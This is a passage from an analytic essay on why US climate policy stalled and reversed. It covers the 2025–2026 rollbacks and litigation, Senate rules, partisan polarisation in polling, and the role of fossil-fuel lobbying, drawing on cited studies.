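Six weeks after the ruling, Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, its first large climate law. This came 34 years after Hansen's testimony and a year after the IPCC called human influence "unequivocal". The act offered about $370 billion over ten years, mostly in tax credits for clean power, electric cars and factories. Modellers expected it to bring US emissions to about 40% below the 2005 level by 2030, compared with about 30% without it. It passed the Senate 51 to 50, with Vice-President Kamala Harris breaking the tie, and no Republican in either chamber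 voted for it.

### The reversal since 2025

Trump returned to office in January 2025, and that July he signed a budget law that ended many of these credits early. It too passed the Senate by 51 to 50. The credit for electric cars ended in September 2025. Wind and solar projects qualify only if construction started by early July 2026 or they enter service by the end of 2027. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and batteries remain available into the 2030s. Because so much of the investment went to Republican districts, supporters of the 2022 law had hoped that Republicans would protect the credits, but they did so only in part at best.

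On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave the UNFCCC, the IPCC and 64 other bodies. In the memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), he says only that membership is "contrary to the interests of the United States" and doesn't mention climate science.

No other country has announced that it will leave the UNFCCC. A withdrawal takes effect a year after written notice. The legality of a US withdrawal is uncertain because the Senate consented to the treaty in 1992 and the Constitution doesn't specify whether a president acting alone can withdraw from such a treaty. The Supreme Court declined to settle the question in 1979. Sue Biniaz, a former US climate negotiator, told Carbon Brief that the mainstream legal view is that a president can.

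EPA then repealed the endangerment finding. In its August 2025 proposal, it had argued, among other things, that climate science was too uncertain to support the finding, drawing on a report by five outside scientists chosen by the Department of Energy. That September, the National Academies replied that the evidence of harm was "beyond scientific dispute". In January 2026, a federal court ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and a fair balance of views.

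According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, when EPA published the final repeal in February, it argued that the Clean Air Act covers only pollutants with direct local or regional effects, that emissions from new US vehicles are too small to endanger anyone, and that regulating them is costly and futile. Scientific uncertainty is no longer among the main reasons, so the agency abandoned its central climate rule without having to show that the scientific consensus was wrong. It claims that the repeal will save over $1.3 trillion (Oil & Gas Journal, *Health, environmental groups sue EPA over Trump administration change to climate rules*, 2026).

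The argument that vehicles are too small a source would excuse almost any source of emissions, because the total is made up of similar shares. It has some force, since no single country's cars decide the climate, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2007, when it held that the agency could reduce the danger in steps.

The EPA next turned to power plants. In 2024 Joe Biden's administration had required coal plants due to run beyond 2039, and new gas plants running most of the time, to capture 90% of their CO2 by 2032. EPA (2026) repealed most of these standards on 14 September and proposed to repeal every remaining limit on greenhouse gases from power plants. It estimates that the repeal will save up to $310 billion and the proposal only $370 million in compliance costs. The proposal matters mainly for its legal effect, since it would leave the industry with no federal greenhouse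 gas standard. The repeal was due to take effect on 16 November, and *EPA Power Repeal Tests Clean Air Act Limits* (Jones, 2026) reports that opponents have sued.

### What the courts have yet to decide

Health and environmental groups sued over the endangerment repeal the day EPA published it, and 24 states followed in March. Their cases are before the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 5 October the court refused to suspend the repeal while it considers the cases, and refused to pause the cases while EPA reconsiders its decision, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026). It gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments, so a ruling is probably far off.

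The losing side will almost certainly take the case to the Supreme Court. Bloomberg Government's *EPA Endangerment Rollback Primed for Lengthy Legal Road Ahead* (2026) describes the Court as very different from the one that first considered the question. None of the five justices in the 2007 majority remains, and John Roberts, who wrote one of the dissents, is still Chief Justice. If the courts accept that the Clean Air Act gives EPA no authority over greenhouse gases, future presidents couldn't restore the rules without a new law. If EPA wins on one of its narrower arguments instead, they might still be able to try to restore them.

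The Supreme Court is already considering a related case, *Suncor v. Boulder*. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued oil companies in 2018 for damages from climate change, accusing them of hiding what they knew about the harm their products would do. Colorado's highest court let the case proceed in May 2025 by a vote of 5 to 2. The companies say federal law pre-empts, or overrides, such state-law claims. More than two dozen similar suits could depend on the ruling, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026).

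The Trump administration supports the companies. Its lawyers told the Court that suits like Boulder's would let state judges "supplant EPA as the primary domestic regulator" of greenhouse gases, even though EPA was denying that the Clean Air Act gives it that role. The law professor Michael Gerrard thinks EPA's repeal of the endangerment finding weakened the government's case (Chemnick 2026, *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*). The administration can still argue that the Constitution reserves interstate and international matters to the federal government, whether or not the government chooses to act.

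Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter* reports that at the hearing on 5 October, the justices seemed reluctant to accept that the Constitution forbids these suits, although they doubted that the suits could succeed. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, saw no clear majority. Only eight justices are taking part, because Samuel Alito withdrew a week before the hearing, and a tie would leave the Colorado ruling standing. The justices could also decide that the case isn't ready for them, since no court has yet held a trial. The Court had not ruled by mid-November, and the law firm Beveridge & Diamond expects a ruling before July 2027 (*Climate Change and State Authority*).

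If the companies win this case and EPA wins on the Clean Air Act, there will be no federal regulation of greenhouse gases under that act and no remedy in state courts, unless Congress intervenes.

### How much did the institutions matter?

Some political scientists blame the country's slow action on its system of government more than on any opinion about climate. A new law needs approval from the House, the Senate and the president, and the Senate's own procedures make passing one harder.

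| Measure | Support in the Senate | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy tax, 1993 | No majority on the Finance Committee | Simple majority | Dropped for a small fuel tax |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997–2001 | No vote, but 95–0 against its terms in advance | Two-thirds | Never ratified |
| McCain–Lieberman cap, 2003 | 43–55 | Simple majority | Failed |
| Lieberman–Warner cap, 2008 | 48–36, or 54 in favour with absent supporters | 60 | Failed |
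| Waxman–Markey cap, 2009–10 | No vote | 60 | Died |
| Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | 51–50 | Simple majority | Passed, cut back in 2025 |
| Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, 2022 | 69–27 | Two-thirds | Ratified |

Under the filibuster, senators can prolong debate on most bills until 60 of the 100 vote to end it, so 41 can block a bill that the majority wants. Each state has two senators whatever its population, so in principle senators from the 21 least populous states, home to about 11% of Americans, could block a climate bill.

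The main way around the filibuster is a budget procedure called reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. A rule named after the same Robert Byrd limits it to measures that change spending or revenue. Taxes qualify, as in 1993, and so do subsidies, but ordinary limits on emissions generally don't. This is a large part of why the 2022 law pays companies to build clean energy rather than requiring them to stop polluting.

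Even so, the filibuster explains less than its reputation suggests. The 1993 tax and both McCain–Lieberman bills lacked even a simple majority. The 2008 bill had majority support but faced a veto. Only Waxman–Markey might have become law under simple majority rule, and the evidence for that is mixed. In June 2010 the Senate rejected a resolution to overturn EPA's endangerment finding by 53 to 47, with six Democrats voting for it, so a narrow majority supported some kind of climate policy. But a senator could defend the finding and still oppose a national cap. In April 2009, 26 Democrats had joined the Republicans to keep the 60-vote requirement for cap and trade by stopping their own leaders from using reconciliation.

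The two-thirds rule for treaties is harder to get round. Senators from 17 states with about 7% of the population could in principle block one. Kyoto was far short of the votes it needed, though judging by 1997 it would have failed under any voting rule. The Senate did approve the Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of strong greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. It passed with 21 Republican votes, even though the parties were deeply divided on climate, and had the support of American manufacturers who had substitutes to sell.

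Obama joined the Paris Agreement without Senate approval, arguing that it imposed no binding legal obligations on the United States and so wasn't a treaty in the constitutional sense. This meant that any later president could leave just as easily. Trump took the country out in November 2020, Biden rejoined on his first day in office, and Trump ordered a second exit on his first day back.

The UNFCCC may be harder to rejoin. Some legal scholars think the Senate's 1992 consent still stands, so a future president could rejoin within 90 days. Gerrard points out that nobody has tested this in court, and Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, thinks the United States would need the Senate's approval again.

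A new administration can also undo regulations, but more slowly. It must publish a proposal, take comments and defend its reasons in court, which usually takes a year or more. Since 2015 the federal government has issued three sets of CO2 rules for existing power plants. Courts suspended the first and struck down the second, and EPA has now repealed the third, years before its main deadlines. In those eleven years, no existing American power plant has had to cut its CO2 emissions to meet a federal limit.

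## Why did Americans divide by party over climate change?

In 1990, Democrats and Republicans worried about global warming almost equally. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, used Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 to measure how the parties diverged. She scored each person's total worry about six environmental problems from 0 to 18. In 1990, a liberal Democrat scored about 1 point higher than a conservative Republican of the same age, income, education, race and sex. The gap grew to 2.1 points in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010. By 2010, global warming divided the parties more than any other national problem Gallup asked about, including health care and illegal immigration.

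Gallup has also asked since 1997 whether the effects of global warming have already begun, and since 2001 whether its main cause is human activity or natural change. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) compiles the answers up to 2016. The March 2026 figures come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Year | Effects have begun: Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Humans are the main cause: Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
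|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52% | 48% | 4 | – | – | – |
| 2001 | 61% | 49% | 12 | 70% | 53% | 17 |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 34 | 72% | 40% | 32 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 | 68% | 31% | 37 |
| 2016 | 75% | 41% | 34 | 84% | 43% | 41 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 | 90% | 28% | 62 |

Until 2008, the gap between the parties on the first question widened mainly because Democrats became more convinced. The steepest drop in Republicans' conviction came in the next two years. An explanation that covers only Republican doubt therefore leaves out much of the change.

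McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, pooled ten of these Gallup polls, each of about 1,000 adults, to test whether other differences between the parties explained the widening gap. The gap can be measured in odds, the share of a group who say warming has begun divided by the share who don't. A Democrat's odds were 1.6 times a Republican's in 2001 and 5.6 times in 2010. With education, income, age, churchgoing and several other traits held constant, the paper's model still implies that the ratio grew nearly fourfold over those nine years. This rules out some simple explanations but can't show what caused the change. Gallup also interviews different people each year, so part of the widening may come from voters who kept their opinions and switched parties.

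The size of the gap depends on how the question is asked. Gallup asks people to choose between human and natural causes. Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026) also let its 3,524 respondents say that they weren't sure or that there was no solid evidence of warming. In that survey, 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans chose human activity, and another 37% of Republicans chose natural patterns. Many Republicans accept that the planet is warming and disagree with scientists mainly about the cause. Muhlenberg College (2025) found that 52% of Republicans saw solid evidence of warming, compared with 94% of Democrats.

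Republicans are also divided by age. About four in ten of those under 30 told Pew that humans are the main cause of climate change, compared with 8% of those aged 65 and over. The gap seems to be recent. According to the University of Chicago's *Americans’ Attitudes and Actions on Climate Change*, 26% of both younger and older Republicans believed in human-driven climate change in 2017, and the share has since risen to 42% among those under 45 but only to 29% among those 45 and older.

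### Politicians divided first

The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group, has scored members of Congress since 1970 by how often they vote its way. Dunlap's figures show that Republicans scored modestly lower than Democrats in the early years. The gap then widened, and in 2017 Republican senators averaged 1% and Democratic senators 93%, according to Eos' *Environmental Ratings Lowest Ever for Congressional Republicans*.

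The scores somewhat exaggerate the gap between the parties, because the group chooses which votes to count and has little reason to choose uncontroversial ones. They also cover far more than climate. The 66 votes behind the 2025 scores included the whole of that year's budget law (Cama 2026, *Greens look to midterms with congressional scorecard*), and members had many reasons to support or oppose it. But the change over time is much too large for the scoring to explain.

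Congress already split along party lines on environmental votes in the early 1970s, when surveys found little difference by party among the public. The first signs of retreat on climate came under George H. W. Bush. When he held a White House climate conference in April 1990, briefing papers warned cabinet members not to say "global warming" or "greenhouse effect", according to Time. McCright and Dunlap date the open break to the 1994 elections, after which the new Republican majority attacked mainstream climate research and promoted the few scientists who rejected it.

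Voters took longer to divide by party. In 1997, Gallup found a gap of only four points between Democrats and Republicans. According to Guber, Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the Kyoto conference that December and found that overall opinion had barely moved, but Democrats and Republicans had begun to drift apart. The gap reached double figures by 2001 and 34 points by 2008.

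So politicians split at least several years before voters did, but this doesn't prove that voters followed them. Dunlap and colleagues note that political scientists still disagree about how much leaders shape their supporters' opinions and how much activists and primary voters push politicians towards the extremes. Activists could have moved first and then influenced both politicians and other voters.

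### Did voters follow their leaders?

An elite cue is a signal from a politician or other prominent figure that tells supporters what their side thinks. In February 2015 Senator James Inhofe, a Republican, brought a snowball into the Senate to cast doubt on global warming. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* recounts how Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator, replied by telling people to choose between the country's scientific societies and "the Senator with the snowball". Few voters can check a study of what is causing the warming, so they have to choose whom to believe. If they choose by party, the gap between Republican and Democratic voters should open when the parties' messages diverge and be widest among people who follow politics.

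In a 2017 study, Jason Carmichael and Robert Brulle combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of public concern about climate change from 2002 to 2013 and estimated how it varied with several possible causes at once. Elite cues, campaigning by advocacy groups, the weather and the state of the economy all helped predict concern. Media coverage did too, but it largely followed the elite cues and the economy. The publication of scientific information had no effect.

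The study had only about 50 quarters of data, and Carmichael and Brulle acknowledge that their model is probably over-fitted, meaning it may partly describe chance patterns. It also measures average concern across the whole country. If cues raise concern among Democrats and lower it among Republicans, that average can stay level while the parties move apart, so the study could miss the effect that matters most here.

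*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) has better evidence because it compares times, countries and issues. In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, conservatives who followed politics closely were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about global warming. Later, exposure to the news became perhaps the strongest predictor of conservative doubt, but it made no difference to conservatives' doubts about evolution, which politicians argue about much less. The United States was also the only country Tesler studied where interest in politics went with both more doubt among conservatives and more belief among liberals.

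Tesler added a national survey experiment, which suggested that Americans would be less sceptical if more Republicans in Congress accepted human-caused warming. This is hard to explain if voters' doubts come entirely from their own values. But such an experiment measures an immediate response, which may fade, and it can't explain why Republican politicians became sceptical.

In *Party Cues in the News*, Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula propose that many Republican voters became sceptical about climate change in reaction to Democrats, rather than by listening to Republican sceptics, as is usually assumed. They analysed decades of news coverage and found that Democratic politicians' messages in favour of climate action were more common and clearer than Republican messages against it. Scepticism tended to rise after Democratic messages became more frequent, and a survey experiment also supported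 their explanation. However, people may not have seen the coverage they analysed, and talk radio or conservative websites could have carried a clearer Republican message than the mainstream outlets did.

Zhou (2016) also found a backlash. In his experiment, Republicans who read messages in favour of climate action became more opposed to government action, and more certain of their opinions, than a control group. The effects were two to three times as large among the third who were most interested in politics. But *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* (Deryugina and Shurchkov, 2016) found that belief in human-caused warming rose when people were given figures on how many scientists agree. Zhou's messages urged people to support climate action, which may be why they provoked more resistance.

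The Gallup figures support the backlash account only in part. Al Gore, Clinton's former vice-president, released his film *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006, and Guber suspects that he energised his opponents as well as his supporters. Yet the share of Republicans who said warming had begun was 45% in March 2006 and 42% two years later, well within the margin of error. It fell much further the following year, to 32%, when Obama took office. But the Democratic share also fell that year, by eight points, which suggests that the recession contributed to both declines. By 2016 both parties were back within a point of their 2008 levels. Since then, the Republican share has fallen again, to 28%, while the Democratic share has risen to 82%.

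### Why were the most numerate people furthest apart?

If people disagreed about climate change because they didn't understand it, those who understand science best should agree most. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested this in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*. They measured the science knowledge and number skills of about 1,500 American adults, and asked them to rate how serious a risk climate change posed, from 0 to 10. They also sorted people by cultural outlook. "Hierarchical individualists", who favour traditional authority and free markets, gave an average rating of about 3, while "egalitarian communitarians", who favour equality and collective action, averaged about 7.

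Concern about climate change rose slightly with science literacy and numeracy among egalitarians but fell slightly among hierarchical individualists, so the gap between the two groups was widest among the people best equipped to follow the evidence.

Kahan and colleagues attribute this to group identity. One person's opinion about the climate has no effect on it, but people can lose the respect of friends and coworkers if they hold an opinion their group rejects. It therefore makes sense for each person to believe what their group believes, even though everyone suffers if the whole country reasons this way. On this reading, people who are good with numbers are better at finding reasons to keep their group's belief.

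The study measured correlations at a single point in time, so it can't show that skill at reasoning widened anyone's disagreement. It also didn't measure party directly, though surveys that did show a similar pattern. In McCright and Dunlap's data, 79% of Democrats with a degree said warming had begun, compared with 59% of those without one. Among Republicans, the figures were 45% and 40%. Pew Research Center now finds that 90% of Democrats with a postgraduate degree blame human activity for warming, compared with 63% of those who stopped at high school. About a fifth of Republicans do so at every level of education.

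These figures show that education does little to raise Republican belief, which is a weaker finding than education lowering it. The clearest reversal appears when people rate their own understanding. Among Republicans who told Gallup that they understood global warming very well, 37% said it had begun, compared with 44% of other Republicans. But *Self-assessed understanding of climate change* (2018) found that among the most conservative respondents, claimed understanding was either unrelated to actual knowledge or associated with less of it, so that group's answers mostly reflected political confidence.

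There is also a simpler explanation for the pattern. Rode and Ditto (2021) point out that people may disagree about facts because they reject unwelcome information or because they get their information from different sources. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that common experiments on motivated reasoning can't separate a wish to protect one's group from an honest difference in prior beliefs. The rule for updating a belief on new evidence shows why:

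new odds = old odds × (chance of this report if the claim is true / chance of this report if it is false)

Suppose two equally clever people start at even odds that humans are the main cause of warming, then read that the IPCC says so. The first thinks the IPCC would be nine times as likely to say this if it were true than if it were false, so her odds become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. The second thinks the IPCC would be just as likely to say it either way, so his odds don't move. They disagree only because they trust different sources, not because either is protecting an identity or has made an arithmetic error. Careful reasoners may apply that trust more consistently than others.

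Tesler's finding about the 1990s is also a problem for the identity account. Attentive conservatives believed the scientists then, though they had the same political identity and the same desire to fit in with their friends. Identity can help explain why the division has lasted, but someone first had to make doubt the conservative position.

### Did people reject the problem because they disliked the remedy?

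Unlike Democrats, Republicans had a reason to doubt climate science, because the proposed remedies were mostly taxes, regulations and an international treaty. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this "solution aversion" in 2014. In one experiment, they showed people the same scientific forecast of rising temperatures with one of two proposed responses. Among Republicans, 22% agreed with the forecast when the response was government regulation, and 55% agreed when it was free-market technology. Democrats' answers hardly changed.

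The effect is striking, but the paper's experiments had only 120 to 188 participants, too few for a precise estimate. Participants may also have used their answers about a forecast to object to regulation, without changing their beliefs about the climate. The basic finding wasn't new, however. UCSB Geography's *American Opinions about the Cause of Climate Change Based on Politics*, a summary of a 2011 brief by the sociologist Lawrence Hamilton, mentions earlier experiments in which people rejected information about a problem because they objected to its possible solutions.

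Solution aversion fits the history of the 1990s fairly well. Conservative groups mobilised against climate science around the time of the 1992 Rio summit, where governments signed the UNFCCC, and voters began to divide by party around the time of Kyoto. It also explains why the doubters were mostly on the right. It works less well as a complete account of voters' views. Republicans disliked taxes and regulation in 1990 too, yet they worried about global warming as much as Democrats did, perhaps because nobody had yet said what dealing with it would cost.

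The 2022 climate law relied on tax credits for companies, which ought to offend conservatives less than a cap or a tax. If dislike of the remedies were the main obstacle, Republican belief in climate change should have recovered afterwards, but in Gallup's polls it is now lower than in 2016. The comparison isn't clean, since a Democratic president signed the law and Republicans objected to its cost, but it suggests that changing the remedy isn't enough once the parties have taken sides.

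### How much did deliberate strategy matter?

In 2002 the Republican pollster Frank Luntz wrote a memo advising his party on how to talk about the environment. On global warming, he told Republicans to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". He said voters thought that scientists still disagreed, and would change their minds about the policy if they came to think the science was settled. He also recommended saying "climate change" because it sounded less frightening than "global warming". Guber describes the memo's wider purpose as reassuring voters that Republicans cared about the environment while their policies suggested otherwise.

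The memo is good evidence of Luntz's intent, because he wrote that the scientific debate was closing against his side and so wasn't advising Republicans to report the state of the research. It is much weaker evidence that the memo itself divided the parties. Luntz told Republicans to "continue" the tactic, so it already existed, and George W. Bush had cited incomplete science when he rejected Kyoto a year earlier. By 2001 the parties were already 12 points apart on whether warming had begun.

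The division grew quickly afterwards. According to Dunlap's figures, the gap between Republicans and Democrats in the share who thought the news exaggerated global warming rose from 10 percentage points in 1997 to 38 in 2004. But the Bush administration, conservative media and industry-funded groups were all spreading similar messages, and no study can separate the effect of Luntz's memo from theirs. In 2019 Luntz told a committee of Senate Democrats that he had been wrong and asked people to stop using his advice.

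### Where Republicans support climate measures

Republicans look much less hostile to climate action when pollsters ask about particular measures or leave the government out of the question. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reported that in March 2026, 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more about climate change, compared with 87% of Democrats. A month later, Napolitan News (2026) reported that 64% of Republicans called fighting climate change important, compared with 93% of Democrats. The second figure surely overstates Republican support for action, because calling something important does not commit respondents to supporting any measure.

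In a 2020 Pew survey, almost nine in ten Republicans favoured planting about a trillion trees to absorb carbon, and more than three-quarters favoured a tax credit for companies that capture their emissions. Both measures would require little from voters or the fossil fuel industry, which is probably part of their appeal.

In *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (2018), Leaf Van Boven, Phillip Ehret and David Sherman described a climate policy to Democrats and Republicans and varied which party's politicians supported it. Both groups liked a policy more when their own party backed it, and the party label often mattered more than whether the policy was a carbon tax or cap and trade. People also thought that other members of their party cared more about the label than they did themselves. A politician who makes the same mistake will expect voters to punish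 crossing party lines more than they would if they judged the policy alone.

In practice, policies soon become associated with a party. Pew found that the share of Republicans who favoured more solar farms fell from 84% in 2020 to 61% in 2025, even though solar power became cheaper. In those years Biden made clean energy central to his programme and Trump campaigned against it. Early support for a policy is therefore a poor guide to how much support it will have once politicians fight over it.

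### Did the division cause the policy failures?

The early failures to act came before voters divided by party and helped to divide them. Congress dropped Clinton's energy tax in 1993, and the Senate voted unanimously against Kyoto's terms in 1997, the year Gallup measured a four-point gap between the parties. The arguments over Kyoto then gave politicians and campaigners a reason to tell voters which side they were on. A fight over costs could turn into a fight over science because it was easier to cast doubt on the problem in public than to object to the cost of solving it.

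By 2010 the division was also causing climate policy to fail. McCright and Dunlap report that scepticism about climate change had become a test of loyalty for Republican candidates in that year's elections. Bob Inglis, a conservative congressman from South Carolina who accepted the science and had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary by 71% to 29%. Climate wasn't the only reason, since he had also angered voters by supporting the bank bailout, but other Republicans could see that supporting climate action was politically risky. Activist groups linked to the Tea Party, a conservative movement that arose in 2009, were campaigning against the Waxman–Markey bill, and Republican support for a national cap on emissions disappeared.

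Climate might have become a partisan issue even without these fights. Antonio and Brulle (2011), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics*, stress that the split was tied to a wider polarization of American politics. Guber's data support this: between 1990 and 2010 the parties also moved apart on air pollution, toxic waste and the loss of rainforests, although none of these issues had a counterpart to the Kyoto Protocol or Al Gore. Climate still divided the parties most, so the wider trend can't explain the whole split. But better-chosen messengers and cheaper remedies would have had to work against that trend, and might only have delayed the division.

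## Who stood to lose from climate policy, and how did they block it?

Clinton's energy tax and the Kyoto Protocol would both have cost particular companies and their workers a lot of money.

Suppose a policy is worth $10 to each of 100 million people and costs ten firms $50 million each. The benefits total $1 billion and the costs $500 million, so the winners could repay the firms in full and keep $5 each. But the economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake tend to beat large groups whose members each have little at stake, because only the small group has a reason to organise.

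To put numbers on this, suppose every $1 million of lobbying shifts the policy's chance of passing by five percentage points. Lobbying then pays if

amount at stake × change in probability > amount spent

A firm that spends $1 million against the policy protects 5% of the $50 million it stands to lose, or $2.5 million, so it comes out ahead even if the other nine firms do nothing. Someone who gives $10 to a campaign for the policy raises its chances by 0.00005 percentage points, which is worth about a two-thousandth of a cent to her. She would also get her $10 benefit if the policy passed without her help. All 100 million people together would gain $50 million from each $1 million they spent, twenty times what the firm protects, but none of them has a reason to contribute first.

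The costs of a policy like this are concentrated on a few organised groups, while the benefits are spread thinly over many people. Climate policy is a harder case than the example because most of the people who would benefit live in other countries or haven't been born.

### Who would have paid

Coal companies had much more to lose from a carbon price than oil companies did. Burning a tonne of coal releases about two tonnes of CO2, so a price of $20 per tonne of CO2 would add around $40 to the cost of a tonne of coal, more than double what mines in Wyoming usually charge. The same carbon price would add only about $9 to a barrel of oil, or 18 cents to a gallon of petrol, and most drivers would have kept driving.

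Electric utilities were divided. A utility that had built coal plants to run for 40 years stood to lose much of the plants' value, while one with nuclear reactors could sell the same electricity at a higher price. American carmakers worried more about fuel-economy standards, because they made most of their profits on pickups and other large vehicles.

Meng estimated in *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets* that the Waxman–Markey cap-and-trade bill would have reduced the market value of listed companies by $150 billion, with larger losses in carbon-intensive industries.

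Workers in these industries also had a lot to lose. By Olson's argument, they should be hard to organise because there are so many of them. Unions overcome this by offering members benefits that outsiders don't get, or by making everyone in a workplace pay dues. A union built this way can then lobby too. The United Mine Workers campaigned against Kyoto, and for years the United Auto Workers sided with Detroit's carmakers against stricter fuel-economy standards.

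The political scientist Matto Mildenberger builds on this in *Carbon Captured* (2020), which compares the United States, Australia and Norway. He argues that carbon-intensive industries have "double representation" because their owners have influence in right-wing parties and their unions have influence in left-wing ones, so they help shape policy whoever wins the election.

In the United States, Democrats from oil and coal states led the resistance to the energy tax and to Kyoto. Henry Waxman could write his climate bill only after he won the chair of the House energy committee, by 137 votes to 122, from John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had long defended the car industry. In 2021, when Democrats needed every one of their votes in the Senate, Joe Manchin of West Virginia made them drop a plan to pay utilities for adding clean power and fine those that fell behind. He accepted the tax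 credits of the Inflation Reduction Act a year later.

Mildenberger's argument explains why Democratic majorities achieved so little on climate policy. It is less useful for explaining Republican opposition since 2010, which has extended well beyond politicians from coal and oil districts.

### What the lobbying records show

American law requires lobbyists to report who pays them, how much they are paid, and which subjects they lobby on. From these reports, Brulle (2018) estimated in *The climate lobby* that organisations spent more than $2 billion on federal climate lobbying between 2000 and 2016, or 3.9% of all federal lobbying spending. Utilities spent $554 million, fossil fuel companies $370 million and the transport industry $252 million. With the big business associations included, these industries outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one.

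That ratio compares industries, not opponents and supporters, and some companies in the larger group wanted a climate law. Utilities with a lot of gas-fired capacity lobbied for Waxman–Markey, for example, while those with a lot of coal lobbied against it. But Brulle cites Jacob Grumbach's finding that some companies belonged to both a coalition that supported a cap and one that opposed it. Grumbach thinks these companies would have preferred no law and wanted a say in its terms in case one passed.

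Spending also rose and fell with the chance of a climate law passing. It was $58 million in 2001–02, when a strong bill was unlikely to pass, and $716 million in 2009–10, when Democrats held Congress and the presidency. By 2015–16 it had dropped to $154 million.

Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2024), in *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, tried to separate spending against climate policy from spending for it, using data that now run from 2001 to 2025. Listed companies that lobbied on climate spent an average of $267,000 a year against climate policy and $195,000 for it, much less lopsided than ten to one. Over the whole period, oil and gas companies spent $262 million against it and utilities spent $251 million, but utilities were also the biggest spenders in favour.

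Lobbyists don't have to report which side they are on, so Leippold and colleagues inferred it mainly from whether a company's executives gave money to Republicans or Democrats. Their estimates agree reasonably well with other measures of companies' positions. But a company whose executives gave to Republicans would count as an opponent even if it lobbied for wind subsidies, so the totals for each side are rough.

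### How much did lobbying hurt Waxman–Markey?

The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated the effect of all this spending on one bill in *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019). They first had to work out which companies would gain or lose from Waxman–Markey without relying on the companies' own statements. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy*, from Meng's research group, explains that people could bet on whether the bill would pass, and that the price of the bet showed how likely the market thought this was. Meng and Rode compared that price with company share prices. In simplified form, they estimated b for each company in

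unusual change in share price = b × change in the bill's chance of passing

If a company's shares fall by an extra 1% whenever the bill's chances rise by 10 percentage points, then b is −0.1, and a bill certain to pass would cut the company's value by 10% compared with a bill that had no chance.

Companies with more to gain or lose from the Waxman–Markey climate bill spent more on lobbying. Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, lists General Electric among the expected winners, and Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford among the losers. The winners spent more in total, but the losers' lobbying had a larger effect. According to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%. Earlier research had put the worldwide climate damage from the bill's failure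 at $467 billion. Meng and EPIC's Rode attributed 13% of that to lobbying, or about $60 billion.

The estimate depends on a game-theoretic model of lobbying and on a betting market that may have misjudged the bill. McMahon notes in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion* that the estimate leaves out private firms and advocacy groups, which accounted for about 14% of the spending. Meng and Rode also couldn't be sure how much the BP oil spill, the rise of the Tea Party or the death of Senator Edward Kennedy affected the bill. Even if their numbers are right, the bill would have had a 45% chance of failing without any lobbying. Lobbying was a substantial cause of the failure, but probably not the main one.

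Olson's example also needs adjusting because some of the gains here were concentrated too. General Electric sold wind turbines, and it had as much reason to organise as Marathon Oil. Meng and Rode suggest that the losers may have been better organised or better informed, but they didn't have the data to tell. I think the Senate's rules are a more likely reason, since opponents needed only 41 votes and supporters needed 60. Brulle cites a study of 98 policy disputes by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, who found a strong bias towards leaving things as they are and few consistent effects of money.

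One way to reduce opposition is to compensate those who stand to lose. The Waxman–Markey bill would have given away about 85% of its emission permits at first, partly for this reason. emLab reports that choosing more carefully which companies got free permits could have improved the bill's chances of passing.

### Utilities in the states

Many states passed laws requiring utilities to get a minimum share of their electricity from renewable sources. In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), the political scientist Leah Stokes studied these laws in Texas, Kansas, Arizona and Ohio. She found that opponents often failed to stop the first laws because nobody could tell how much the laws would change, which she calls the "fog of enactment". Once wind and solar began to take business from utilities and fossil fuel companies, those companies worked to weaken the laws by lobbying legislators and regulators,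 funding candidates and campaigning among voters.

Ohio's legislators passed their renewable energy law almost unanimously in 2008, froze it in 2014 and cut it back in 2019. The 2019 law also gave over $1 billion to two nuclear plants owned by a subsidiary of the utility FirstEnergy, and subsidized two old coal plants. FirstEnergy had paid about $60 million to a group controlled by Larry Householder, the speaker of the state House, and in 2023 a federal jury convicted him of racketeering. Nuclear plants emit no CO2, so the company was defending its own assets regardless of their emissions.

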